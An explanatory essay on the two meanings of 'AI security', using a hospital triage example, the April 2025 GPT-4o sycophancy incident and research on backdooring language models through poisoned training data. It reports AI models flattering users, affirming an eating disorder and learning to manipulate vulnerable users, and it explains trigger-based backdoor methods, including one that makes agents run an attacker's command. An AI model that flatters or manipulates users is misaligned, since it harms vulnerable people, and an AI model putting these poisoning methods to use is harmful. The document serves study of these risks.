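# AI safety and the security of AI systems: the two meanings of "AI security"

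## What is being protected, and from whom

AI safety is work to keep AI systems from harming people and the world around them, whether or not anyone attacks the system. "AI security" is a looser term that covers two kinds of work. Security of AI protects an AI system, its data and its weights from attackers. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has a copy can run and alter the model. Security from AI protects the public or the state from harm that AI does or that people do with it, and it overlaps heavily with AI safety.

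Security of AI means protecting the system from outside threats, while security from AI means protecting the outside world from the system or whoever is using it. Both meanings are in official use. The network equipment maker Cisco (2025) defined AI security as protecting AI systems from unauthorized use, attacks on their availability and tampering. The British government used a meaning closer to the second in February 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and put national security and criminal misuse at the centre of its work. In *Not All Anquan Is the Same*, Zhao (2026) uses that renaming to show that the English words "safety" and "security" are not interchangeable, and borrows a distinction from the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, in which safety is about the system harming its environment and security is about the environment harming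 the system.

Zhao's complaint is about Chinese, in which the single word *anquan* means both safety and security. Zhao proposes a separate word, *anbao*, for security. Russian also uses one word for both. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from nuclear diplomacy of when this mattered. When American officials considered working with other countries to reduce the risks of nuclear weapons, they often found it easier to share techniques against accidents than techniques against malicious people, since the latter could expose weak points in their own systems. They had to specify which kind they were offering, in languages that had one word for both.

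### Two questions that usually travel together

The fields differ in whether they protect the system or the people and world around it, and in whether there is an attacker. An attacker is someone who deliberately tries to make the system fail, leak information or serve their own ends, and who adapts to its defences.

What is being protected and what it is being protected from are separate questions, but their answers often come in pairs. For example, a brake engineer protects people from accidents, while a bank protects its own vault from thieves. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, defines safety and security mainly by what is being protected. Safety means preventing a system from harming its surroundings, and security means preventing those surroundings, which are often hostile, from harming the system. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025),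 in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, distinguish the two by intent alone. They define AI safety as avoiding unintended harm and AI security as withstanding intentional attacks. Other researchers have taken up this distinction, and the survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) adopts their definitions outright.

Qi and colleagues discuss the "objectives of protection" and the threat model under separate headings. A threat model states what is protected, from whom, and what that opponent can do. In their account, safety researchers have historically studied mostly accidents and security researchers mostly adversaries, but safety researchers increasingly study adversaries too.

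There is good reason to follow Qi and colleagues here, because each question alone leaves out something a practitioner needs. Knowing only that an attack was intentional doesn't show who was hurt. A thief who copies a model and a saboteur who makes it misdirect ambulances are both intentional attackers, but the consequences for an ambulance service are very different. A practitioner who knows only what is being protected can't tell whether anyone will try again by a different route.

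Whether a rule is a safety or a security requirement depends on the source of risk one has in mind and "not on how the constraint is written", as *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) puts it. For example, a hospital might tell its software never to delete a patient's record until a nurse has confirmed the deletion. That rule guards against both a program that makes mistakes and an intruder who has taken control of it.

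The question also doesn't always have a clear yes-or-no answer. Qi and colleagues point to users who feed a system strange inputs out of curiosity or for fun, as happened with Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released in 2016. Karanikas (2018), in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Safety and Security*, a short review from aviation, argues that intent has to refer to the outcome rather than the action, because many accidents begin with someone deliberately doing something that later turns out to have been a mistake. A nurse who overrides a warning to save time acts on purpose but is not an attacker. Official practice does not always follow this distinction. Investigators handled the 2015 crash of Germanwings flight 9525 as a safety event, although the co-pilot had caused it deliberately.

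### The grid, with a hospital in it

Engineers in older industries confused "safety" and "security" well before AI. In *The SEMA referential framework*, Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet (2010) compared uses of the two words in power grids, nuclear generation and telecommunications, and found inconsistencies and overlaps. Their framework distinguishes the system from its environment, and malicious risks from accidental ones. As Karanikas describes it, security risks are malicious, begin in the environment and may affect the system, while safety risks are accidental, begin in the system and may affect the environment.

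Karanikas objects that attackers can be inside the system, as in 1984, when two of Indira Gandhi's bodyguards killed her, and that accidents can start outside it, as at Fukushima in 2011, where the initiating event was a natural disaster. Both objections are much weaker if the grid records only where the harm occurs, not where its cause began.

A hypothetical hospital emergency department uses an AI assistant that reads each patient's admission notes and record, then proposes how urgently a doctor should see them. Nurses can overrule the assistant, but they usually do not on busy nights.

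| Where the harm lands | No attacker | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| **People and the world around the system** | The assistant rates heart attacks in women too low, because its training records held few of them. | An extortion gang alters the training records so that the assistant sends urgent patients to the back of the queue. |
| **The system itself** | A burst pipe in the server room ruins the disk that holds the weights. | A thief copies the weights. |

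Everybody agrees on two of these cells: the underrated heart attacks are a matter for AI safety, and the theft is a matter for the security of AI. The definitions classify the other two cells differently, which shows that the questions are separate. Under Lin and colleagues' definition, the gang is a security case because someone intended the harm. Under Khlaaf's, it is a safety case because the thing to prevent is a system harming people. Khlaaf makes the general point that a threat can count as one kind of hazard, and that a safety assessment can often include the threat model. The burst pipe gets the opposite classifications. Nobody intended it, so it is a safety case under Lin and colleagues' definition, but it is a security case under Khlaaf's, which covers harmful outside conditions as well as hostile people. In practice, neither field spends much time on burst pipes, which are the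 responsibility of whoever runs the backups.

Two different faults can put a system in the cell with the heart attacks. One is misalignment, in which a model pursues something other than what its developers or users intended. The hospital wanted the sickest patients seen first, but the assistant learned from old records to predict whom doctors had seen first, and that included the people who complained loudest. The other fault, which is harder to notice, is that the system does what it was asked to do and still causes harm. The hospital asked for a shorter average wait, the assistant achieved it by moving quick cases forward, and a patient with a complicated emergency that was slow to treat died waiting.

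Khlaaf makes this point against much of the AI field, which in Khlaaf's view has confused safety with a system doing what its makers intended. In the paper's example, an ordinary requirement for a self-driving car is that it get into the correct lane before a turn. The safety requirement is that it not cross a lane boundary if doing so would force another road user to speed up, slow down or corner at more than two metres per second squared. A car could always meet the first requirement and still break the second every day. So even complete alignment would not remove every hazard in this cell.

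A single incident can also occupy more than one cell. If the burst pipe stops the assistant on a Saturday night, the system is damaged at once and patients start to suffer an hour later. When an attacker is involved, Qi and colleagues describe this progression as a causal chain. Someone compromises a part of the system that security was meant to protect, the system begins to behave abnormally, and people or property come to harm. The chain starts as a failure of security and ends as a failure of safety. It can also stop early, since the thief with the copied weights may never harm a patient.

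### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Information security has a long-established checklist for protecting a system, which also applies when the system is an AI. Confidentiality means that secrets stay secret, integrity means that nobody alters anything without permission, and availability means that the system keeps working for those entitled to use it. Qi and colleagues apply all three to an AI system's data, its weights and what the model does when someone uses it.

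| | Data | Weights | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Confidentiality** | Patient records and logs of past sessions stay private. | No outsider obtains a copy. | Answers do not give away training records or the operator's hidden instructions. |
| **Integrity** | Nobody changes the training records without permission. | Nobody changes the stored numbers. | The assistant does its intended job even on input that someone built to mislead it. |
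| **Availability** | Records are there when the assistant needs them. | Training produces a usable model, and staff can load it. | Ratings arrive while the patient is still waiting. |

Ordinary software and its data can often be protected separately, but a trained model can reveal the data it was trained on. Neural networks memorise parts of their training data, sometimes word for word, so an outsider who can only query the model may still extract records from it, even if the database is secure. Membership inference is a subtler attack. The attacker already has a person's record, gives it to the model, and judges from the model's prediction whether that record was in the training data. For a shopping site this may be a small leak, but if a clinic trained the model on its own patients, learning that a record was included reveals that the person was a patient there.

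Integrity failures can also spread from one asset to another. In data poisoning, an attacker plants material in the training data so that the finished model misbehaves. The gang attacking the hospital never touches the weights file. The hospital's own staff produce that file by their normal procedure, so it will pass every check that it is the one they produced. Even when the data and the weights are both clean, an attacker can make the model misbehave with a single crafted input, for example by hiding instructions in a document it reads (prompt injection).

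A simple attack on availability floods the system with dummy requests. Qi and colleagues also describe "sponge examples", inputs designed to make a model use as much energy and time as possible on each answer, so that fewer requests do the same damage. An attacker can also poison the training data so that the training run produces a model too poor to use. Cisco adds accountability to the usual three security properties.

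An assistant could leak no data, resist all tampering and never go down, yet still underrate heart attacks in women for ten years. Lin and colleagues note that a medical AI can be secure against data breaches but unsafe because of bias, while a self-driving car can be safe in normal traffic but open to remote hacking. The history of medical devices suggests that institutions do not address both safety and security without being pushed. Federal quality rules already required American manufacturers to manage safety risks, as Qi and colleagues note, but the Food and Drug Administration had to issue guidance in 2014 to get them to consider cybersecurity explicitly. Legislation made this a requirement in 2022.

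### The checksum and the forger

Lin and colleagues use an example from communication theory to explain why it matters so much whether there is an attacker, even if the damage is the same. In the example, the thing being protected stays the same and only the source of the trouble changes.

Alice sends Bob a message *m* over a noisy line. To let Bob notice errors, she also sends a checksum *S* = CRC(*m*), a short number she computes from the message with a common public rule called CRC. Bob applies the same rule to the message he receives, *m′*, and checks whether CRC(*m′*) = *S*.

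A simple checksum is the last digit of the sum of a message's digits. Suppose Alice reports that the patient in bed 14 has urgency 2. The digits 1, 4 and 2 add up to 7, so she sends 142 and the checksum 7. If noise turns the 2 into a 5, Bob adds 1, 4 and 5 and gets 10. The last digit is 0, not 7, so he asks Alice to repeat the message. Real checksums work the same way but use a better rule and miss far fewer errors.

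Suppose a forger, Eve, controls the line and also changes the 2 to a 5. She then applies the public rule, replaces the check digit 7 with a 0, and passes both on, so Bob's check succeeds. A better rule would not help him, because Eve can compute anything he can.

Alice and Bob can fix this with a keyed code, which cryptographers call a message authentication code. They share a secret key *k*, and Alice sends *S* = MAC(*m*, *k*) with her message *m*. Eve can still alter the message, but without the key she cannot produce a code that matches the altered version. Bob's check therefore detects both tampering and random noise, whereas the checksum detected only noise. The drawback is that Alice and Bob must agree on a key beforehand and keep it secret.

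Even this remedy works only against the opponent it was designed for. The code does not hide the message from Eve (Alice would need encryption for that) or stop her from cutting the line. If Eve records a genuine message on Monday and sends it again on Tuesday, the code will still be correct unless Alice included a date or serial number in the message. This is why security engineers want a written threat model before they discuss a defence.

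Much of what developers do to make language models behave is closer to a checksum, which detects accidental errors, than to a keyed code, which also detects deliberate tampering. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) states that safety guardrails protect users from unintentional harm but not from a malicious, active attacker. Such guardrails are still worth having, just as checksums are widely used because most transmission errors are noise. Qi and colleagues likewise argue that a safeguard may prevent a great deal of accidental harm even if a determined attacker can get around it. But good results in ordinary use are poor evidence of resistance to attack, because they reflect average rather than worst-case failure.

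The analogy is limited because Bob knows exactly what a correct message is, the one Alice sent, digit for digit, while nobody has an equally exact definition of a correct urgency rating. Khlaaf also observes that the design of a learning system determines how it learns but not what it will learn. There is therefore no equivalent of a keyed code for checking an AI system's judgement, and defenders often have to work without the kind of guarantee Bob has.

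### Security of, with and from AI

Some security professionals use the phrases "security of AI" and "security from AI". *AI Security* (Schneier, 2026), a short November post written after a conference in San Francisco, divides the subject into three topics: security of AI, security with AI, and security from AI. Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, thinks researchers should know which of these they are working on.

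The post doesn't define the two topics, but the prepositions are a fair guide to where each falls on the grid. Security *of* AI covers the cell with the thief and part of the cell with the gang, because poisoning is an attack on the system whatever happens to the patients afterwards. Security *from* AI covers the whole upper row, where people are harmed with or without an attacker. It also includes misuse, where a person uses a working system for a bad purpose without breaking anything. There is no settled classification for misuse. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025), which sets out NVIDIA's approach, classifies it as security, while others count it as safety.

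Security with AI, which means using AI to defend something else, does not fit on the grid. If the hospital uses AI to look for flaws in its payroll software, the AI is neither the thing being protected nor the source of the harm. The burst pipe does not fit in Schneier's division. The gang's attack falls under two headings, and it would be a mistake to list it under only one, because both the training records and the patients need protection, and in many hospitals people in different departments will be responsible for each.

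### Four questions for any failure

For any failure of an AI system, one can ask who was harmed, whether there was an attacker, what test would have found the failure beforehand, and what remedy fits. The first two answers place the failure on the grid. The last two show whether that classification is useful, because if failures in different cells needed the same tests and remedies, the distinction between safety and security would be a matter of preference.

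In the hospital, accidents and attacks need different defences. To find the heart attacks that the assistant underrates, someone has to compare its ratings with what later happened to a large number of patients, checking women and men separately. The remedy is better training data or a rule that sends patients with chest pain to a doctor whatever the rating. The same comparison could miss the gang's tampering if the poisoned records affect only patients with a rare combination of symptoms. Finding the tampering takes people who search for it as an attacker would, and preventing it takes control over who can write to the training records. A second copy of the weights in another building protects against a burst pipe, but each extra copy gives a thief another chance to steal them.

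Khlaaf criticises proposals to rank the harms of AI models with scoring schemes from computer security, such as DREAD. Those schemes rate how severe a vulnerability is and how likely it is to be exploited. A biased rating produced by a model is not a vulnerability in that sense, because it gives an attacker nothing to exploit. The term "red teaming" has also been carried over from computer security, where it means staging a realistic attack to see whether an organisation detects it and responds. AI developers came to use it for probing a model until it produces something harmful, which Khlaaf considers closer to the stress tests that engineers run at the edges of normal operation. A company that reports having red-teamed its model may have done either, and a reader who assumes the wrong one will credit the company with a protection it does not have.

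Asking who was harmed also raises the questions of how much harm is too much and who decides. *The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) compares the standard definitions of safety and security. ISO/IEC Guide 51, the international standard for safety, defines a system as safe when no intolerable risk remains. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, and society's values determine what is tolerable. Computer security commonly means enforcing a policy in which the owner divides the system's states into permitted and forbidden ones, and any entry into a forbidden state is a breach. Singhal argues that, by this measure, the safety frameworks leading AI developers write for their own models are closer to security, since the developer sets the limits and then checks that the model stays within them.

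The hospital could make the same substitution. It might forbid the assistant from discharging anyone, require it to defer to a nurse, and confirm that it has never broken either rule, yet still have more deaths in the waiting room than the townspeople would accept if they knew. Singhal grants that such rules can lower real risk, and an owner may happen to set the limits the public would have chosen. But someone still has to count what happens to patients to learn whether they are safe, because a clean record shows only that the assistant followed the hospital's rules.

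## Harm without an attacker: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran its chatbot ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. A model that agrees with its users or praises them more than the facts warrant is usually called sycophantic. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, repeats an example from Bloomberg. A user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations to celebrate hunger pangs and dizziness, and ChatGPT replied with lines such as "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew."

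By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night its staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April and a longer one on 2 May. In the first, it blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Most of what outsiders know about the cause comes from these two posts, so it depends on how candid OpenAI was about its own mistake.

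The update belongs in the same cell of the grid as the hospital assistant that underrates heart attacks, because nobody had attacked the system and its users bore the risk.

### How training on approval can produce flattery

OpenAI starts from a base model, trains it on examples of good answers, and then uses reinforcement learning. In this stage the model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it, among other things. The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes had each looked beneficial separately, but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

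Approval need not favour flattery by much to have a large effect. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the case where people compare pairs of answers and training then pushes the model toward the kind they prefer. In the idealised form of this training, the new probability of an answer is proportional to

old probability × exp(*βr*),

where *r* is the answer's reward and *β* measures how hard training pushes.

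Suppose a user believes something false, and the untrained model agrees 20% of the time and corrects the user 80% of the time. Raters prefer the agreeing answer in 60 out of 100 comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the standard way of turning comparisons into scores, the reward for agreeing is higher than the reward for correcting by ln(60/40), or about 0.41. If all agreeing answers score alike, and all corrections do too, training multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5 to the power *β*. With *β* = 1, agreement rises from 20% to 27%. With *β* = 5, it rises to 65%, although the raters' preference is mild and hasn't changed. If they had preferred the correction by the same 60 to 40, training with *β* = 5 would have cut agreement to about 3%.

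So the outcome depends on whether the reward favors agreeing with the user or correcting them. To measure this, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. They then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As they increased the number of replies to choose from, the selected reply agreed with the user more often on the questions where agreement had scored higher, and less often on the rest.

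With thumbs-up ratings, unlike paired comparisons, the person who rates the answer also wrote the question. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that this makes models more sycophantic, because people favour answers that match their own beliefs.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, published five months before the update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small models directly on thumbs-up ratings from simulated users. Some of these users gave good ratings when a therapy chatbot encouraged drug use or violence. Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage them, while giving everyone else proper advice. The researchers compare the result to a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, although no attacker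 had planted this one. Because the users were simulated, the experiment doesn't establish how often real ratings would have this effect, and OpenAI described nothing so selective in GPT-4o. Training can also produce bad behaviour that no reward favoured. For example, fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can make it misbehave much more widely.

### What the tests measured

OpenAI put the update through four kinds of check before releasing it.

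| Check | What it measured | What happened in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat performance, personality | Results looked good, but no release test tracked sycophancy. |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by a malicious user, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | These could block a launch. Tests for deception and false statements mostly tracked progress. |
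| A/B test on a small number of users | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers, usage | The users seemed to like the new version. |
| Spot checks by experts | How the model feels to use | Some testers said it "felt" slightly off. |

The A/B test was a weak check for this fault because it relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, the same kind of feedback that training had just used as a reward. A model that has learned to get these ratings will tend to do well on a test that counts them.

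The spot checks came closest to catching the problem. OpenAI's staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but the testers did not name it, and some worried more about the change in tone and style. The company had to choose between good numbers and a few people's vague unease, and it launched because the users in the test had responded well. It later called this "the wrong call". The numbers were evidence that people liked the model, and the choice is easier to understand if one mistakes that for evidence that the model was good for them.

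Researchers had published better tests, in the form of sycophancy benchmarks, by 2023. A common method is to ask a model the same question twice, once neutrally and once with a remark such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". If the remark changes the answer, the model is deferring to the user. Such a test would probably have caught flattery as broad as GPT-4o's. It is less reliable against selective flattery, since Williams and colleagues found that their manipulative models often scored no worse on standard sycophancy benchmarks than they had before training.

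### Security held throughout

The update left confidentiality intact. OpenAI reported no theft of the weights or leak of anyone's conversations, and the flattering answers did not reveal private records or hidden instructions.

Integrity is harder to assess, because the model's behaviour did get worse and ratings from outside the company probably contributed. But nobody appears to have altered anything without permission. OpenAI's staff chose the reward signals, trained the model and approved the release. Users who pressed thumbs-up were using a button OpenAI had provided for rating responses, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests they were trying to corrupt the model. If a group had coordinated its ratings to make ChatGPT praise fasting, that would have been data poisoning and a breach of integrity, even if the resulting model had been identical.

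ChatGPT also stayed available. Users may have lost a useful adviser, but if that counted as a loss of availability, so would every bad answer.

Access controls and encryption would not have helped, because they keep out intruders and there were none. Screening the ratings for bots or organised voting would have left the honest ratings in place, and those were the ones OpenAI suspected. Red teaming is a better candidate, since the user who feigned an eating disorder was doing roughly what a red teamer does. A few people working that way before launch might well have found the fault, but they would have needed a brief to play someone whom flattery puts at risk, rather than a malicious user seeking something the model should refuse to give. Such a person may only want reassurance, and the model fails if it provides it.

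OpenAI limited users' exposure to a few days by keeping an earlier version ready and restoring it quickly, the only practice familiar to security teams that clearly helped. To prevent the exposure altogether, OpenAI would have needed to test for sycophancy, block the release if the model failed, and give less weight to user approval in the reward.

### What OpenAI changed, and how much models still flatter

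In its second post, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It promised to treat behaviour problems, including personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's judgement and the A/B test results looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early, and to announce updates it considered minor, which it had not done in April. It had already said that it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction in training.

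Shapira and colleagues propose a more exact remedy, subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward whenever the model endorses a user's false belief. They prove that a penalty of the right size stops training from increasing sycophancy while changing the trained model as little as possible. But endorsement is hard to detect, because a model can endorse a belief by what it leaves out, and training against an imperfect detector may teach the model to exploit the detector's mistakes.

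Later measurements show that sycophancy outlasted the update. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., *Science*, March 2026) reported that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when users described deception or illegal acts. The Decoder, a technology news site, highlights a mild case from the study, in which someone asked whether it was all right to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. The most popular human reply explained that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

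In a preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) describe an experiment in which 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with either a sycophantic model or a franker one. Compared with the other group, those who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were 10% less willing to make amends. They also rated the model's answers 9% higher in quality, so an A/B test based on such ratings would be misleading.

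Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found less to worry about. Their 1,510 participants said which way they were leaning before making decisions such as how much to invest or how much money to give a stranger. Of the considerations an ordinary chatbot raised, 62% supported the participant's leaning. Yet people who leaned opposite ways ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together after talking to it than people who had talked to no chatbot. When the researchers told the chatbot to be more supportive, this effect nearly disappeared, and participants liked the chatbot slightly less.

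These two results are compatible. Cheng and colleagues compared flattering advice with frank advice, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared it with no advice. Flattering advice can be worse than frank advice and still be better than none. We can learn little from either experiment about people in a mental health crisis, who are most at risk.

Models show little sign of becoming steadily less sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent 60 standard messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, including leading models from September 2026. All of them favoured the user's side, with no significant trend since 2024. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of Google's Gemini models, found that the average sycophancy score rose from 1.43 in generation 2.0 to 1.83 in 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in 3.0. Sycophancy varied widely by subject in Anthropic's figures for its own model Claude, which the programmer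 Simon Willison quoted in May 2026. An automatic classifier found it in 9% of conversations where people sought personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The studies define sycophancy differently, so their figures can't be used to rank the companies.

### The lawsuits

Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, describe 13 complaints filed against the company on 13 and 14 October 2026. Eight came from state attorneys general, who allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety. They cite the sycophancy of some of its models as evidence that the company worked to manipulate users and make them dependent. They also complain of agents that acted against users' intentions. The private plaintiffs include the family of a 15-year-old who died. Their lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) accuse OpenAI of negligence.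 In an earlier suit, reported in July by Carroll (2026) in *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt*, a man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his manic thinking.

These are all allegations. OpenAI has acknowledged that the April update was sycophantic, that releasing it was a mistake and that such behaviour can raise concerns about mental health. These admissions do not establish that a chatbot's flattery caused any particular death or injury, and the complaints cover events well outside the few days when the update was live. On 1 December 2026, the public broadcaster KQED reported in *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* that the families were still finding out whether the law can hold the company responsible.

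### When a quality fault becomes a safety fault

A lot of chatbot flattery, though not all of it, seems to be a matter of ordinary product quality. A chatbot that gushes over a dull poem is annoying, and companies fix annoying products without calling it safety work. In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, participants got slanted advice, but their choices did not become more extreme on average.

A quality fault becomes a safety fault when one can say whom it could seriously hurt and how, and the risk is greater than the public would tolerate. The same tendency can lead a model to praise a dull poem and to praise a user with an eating disorder for going hungry, but only the second meets that test. The number of users also matters. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so if one in 100,000 was in a state where encouragement could be dangerous, that would be 5,000 people.

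Flattery is also hard for the person receiving it to notice. People tend to give good ratings to answers that tell them they were right, so the feedback a company normally uses to find faults can hide this one. Users did complain in April 2025, when the flattery was blatant, but a subtler version might have stayed in place much longer.

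## Tampering with training data

In data poisoning, someone deliberately adds misleading material to a model's training data, often to create a backdoor that only a chosen trigger will activate. The user ratings that helped make GPT-4o worse, by contrast, seem to have been sincere.

### From web page to trigger

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text, much of it from the public web. Post-training then uses example answers and rewards to turn it into an assistant. Few outsiders can alter the post-training data, although an attacker might infiltrate a contractor that supplies some of it. But anyone can publish on the web, and Anthropic points out that personal websites and blog posts may end up in a model's training data.

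An attacker might publish pages on which a certain behaviour always follows an odd phrase. A crawler copies those pages along with billions of others, and the developer trains a model on all of them. The model learns the connection because the phrase reliably predicts what comes next. The behaviour appears only when the finished model reads the phrase. The attacker can arrange this, for example by putting the phrase on a web page that the model will read, or can choose a phrase that victims will type in the course of their work. Prompt injection also uses text that a finished model reads, but it doesn't require tampering with the training.

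Getting material into a training set can be cheap. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of attacks on generative AI, cites an estimate that about $60 would have been enough to poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million captioned images. The collection is a list of web addresses, and someone who buys a lapsed address can change the picture that later users download from it. Developers can defeat this attack by storing a cryptographic fingerprint of each picture when they compile the list, but this doesn't help if the picture was already poisoned when they did so.

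Poisoning can also work without a trigger, by shifting what a model tends to say to everyone. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tested this by adding text to public discussions to favour one of two named rivals. When this text made up 0.1% of the training tokens, a very small model preferred the favoured name 74% of the time, against 55% for the same model trained on clean data. Training the model to follow instructions cut the difference from 19 percentage points to 7, and larger models kept even less of the effect.

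### The 250-document experiment

Most earlier work on poisoned pretraining assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the data. That made large models look safer than small ones, since developers train them on more text and an attacker would have to write more to reach the same percentage. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the learned numbers that make up the weights).

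Their backdoor made a model produce gibberish. To make each poisoned document, they took up to 1,000 characters from an ordinary document, added the trigger, the word SUDO in angle brackets, and followed it with 400 to 900 random tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 of these documents through the training data. Gibberish is low-stakes, and researchers can measure it during pretraining, whereas they can measure many of the more harmful backdoors only after further training. It would still be a nuisance in practice, because someone could put the trigger on a website to stop models from reading the site. A breach of integrity in the training data would then cause a loss of availability later.

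To measure success, the researchers gave each model 300 ordinary passages to continue, with and without the trigger at the end. They compared the perplexity of the continuations, which for a text of *N* tokens is

exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ),

where *p*ᵢ is the probability of each token given those before it. A perplexity of 20 means that the tokens were, on average, as hard to predict as a pick from 20 equally likely ones. An increase of 50 already means visibly damaged text. After 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size, while the continuations without it stayed coherent. With 100 documents the attack failed at every size.

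The researchers also trained the two smaller model sizes on half and on twice the usual amount of clean text, to test whether the amount mattered when model size stayed the same. It made very little difference. In the 600-million-parameter models, the backdoor appeared after roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents with all three amounts of clean text. The researchers repeated each set-up three times with different random seeds.

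The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. That was about 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens used to train the largest model, or roughly one token in 620,000. The last column of the table shows how many such documents an attacker would have needed if success had required poisoning 0.1% of the data, a figure used in earlier research.

| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed to reach 0.1% |
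|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

Attackers need to plant a fixed number of documents rather than a percentage of the training data, so their work doesn't grow with each new generation of models. Meanwhile, the developer has more text to check, which makes the planted documents harder to find. Filtering also gives less protection than it seems to. A filter that removes 99% of planted documents would stop an attacker who planted 250, but an attacker could plant 25,000, which a computer can easily write, and the 250 that remained would be enough.

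Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in attacks with aims other than producing gibberish. They taught a half-trained public model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German at a trigger, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. They also poisoned fine-tuning, the part of post-training in which a model learns from example answers, so that a model would comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present and refuse them otherwise. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

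For the German backdoor in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80%, whatever the size of the dataset. The researchers fitted a formula to those results:

success rate ≈ (2/*n*)^(0.9^*β*),

where *n* is the total number of examples and *β* the number of poisoned ones. According to this formula, making the dataset a hundred times larger, from 1,000 to 100,000, increases the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success by only about a sixth. Other formulas might fit as well, as the researchers acknowledge, so it is better evidence of a weak dependence on *n* than of an exact law.

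### What 250 documents do not buy

Souly and colleagues did not demonstrate a complete attack on a product. Their largest model was small even for 2025, the behaviours they planted were simple, and they inserted the documents into the training data themselves. Anthropic argues that getting documents included is the main obstacle for attackers. Someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could always make the page longer, so knowing that 250 documents are enough may help attackers less than it appears.

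Post-training is another obstacle to poisoning. When Souly and colleagues trained their poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo models on at least 100 examples of German questions with English answers, the backdoor's success rate fell below 30%. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, similar training on 2,000 examples brought it close to zero. The test favoured the defence, though, because the researchers knew which behaviour to train against, even though they did not use the trigger.

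A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that a more dangerous backdoor can survive later training. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data of three small models, then used clean data to train the models as agents, which take actions through tools, in this case by running commands on a computer. When the trigger appeared, the agents issued a command that would have let an outsider run programs on the user's machine. The largest agent did so at least once in 32 attempts on 93% of test prompts, and the smallest on 13%. With a different kind of trigger, the largest agent's figure was about 10%.

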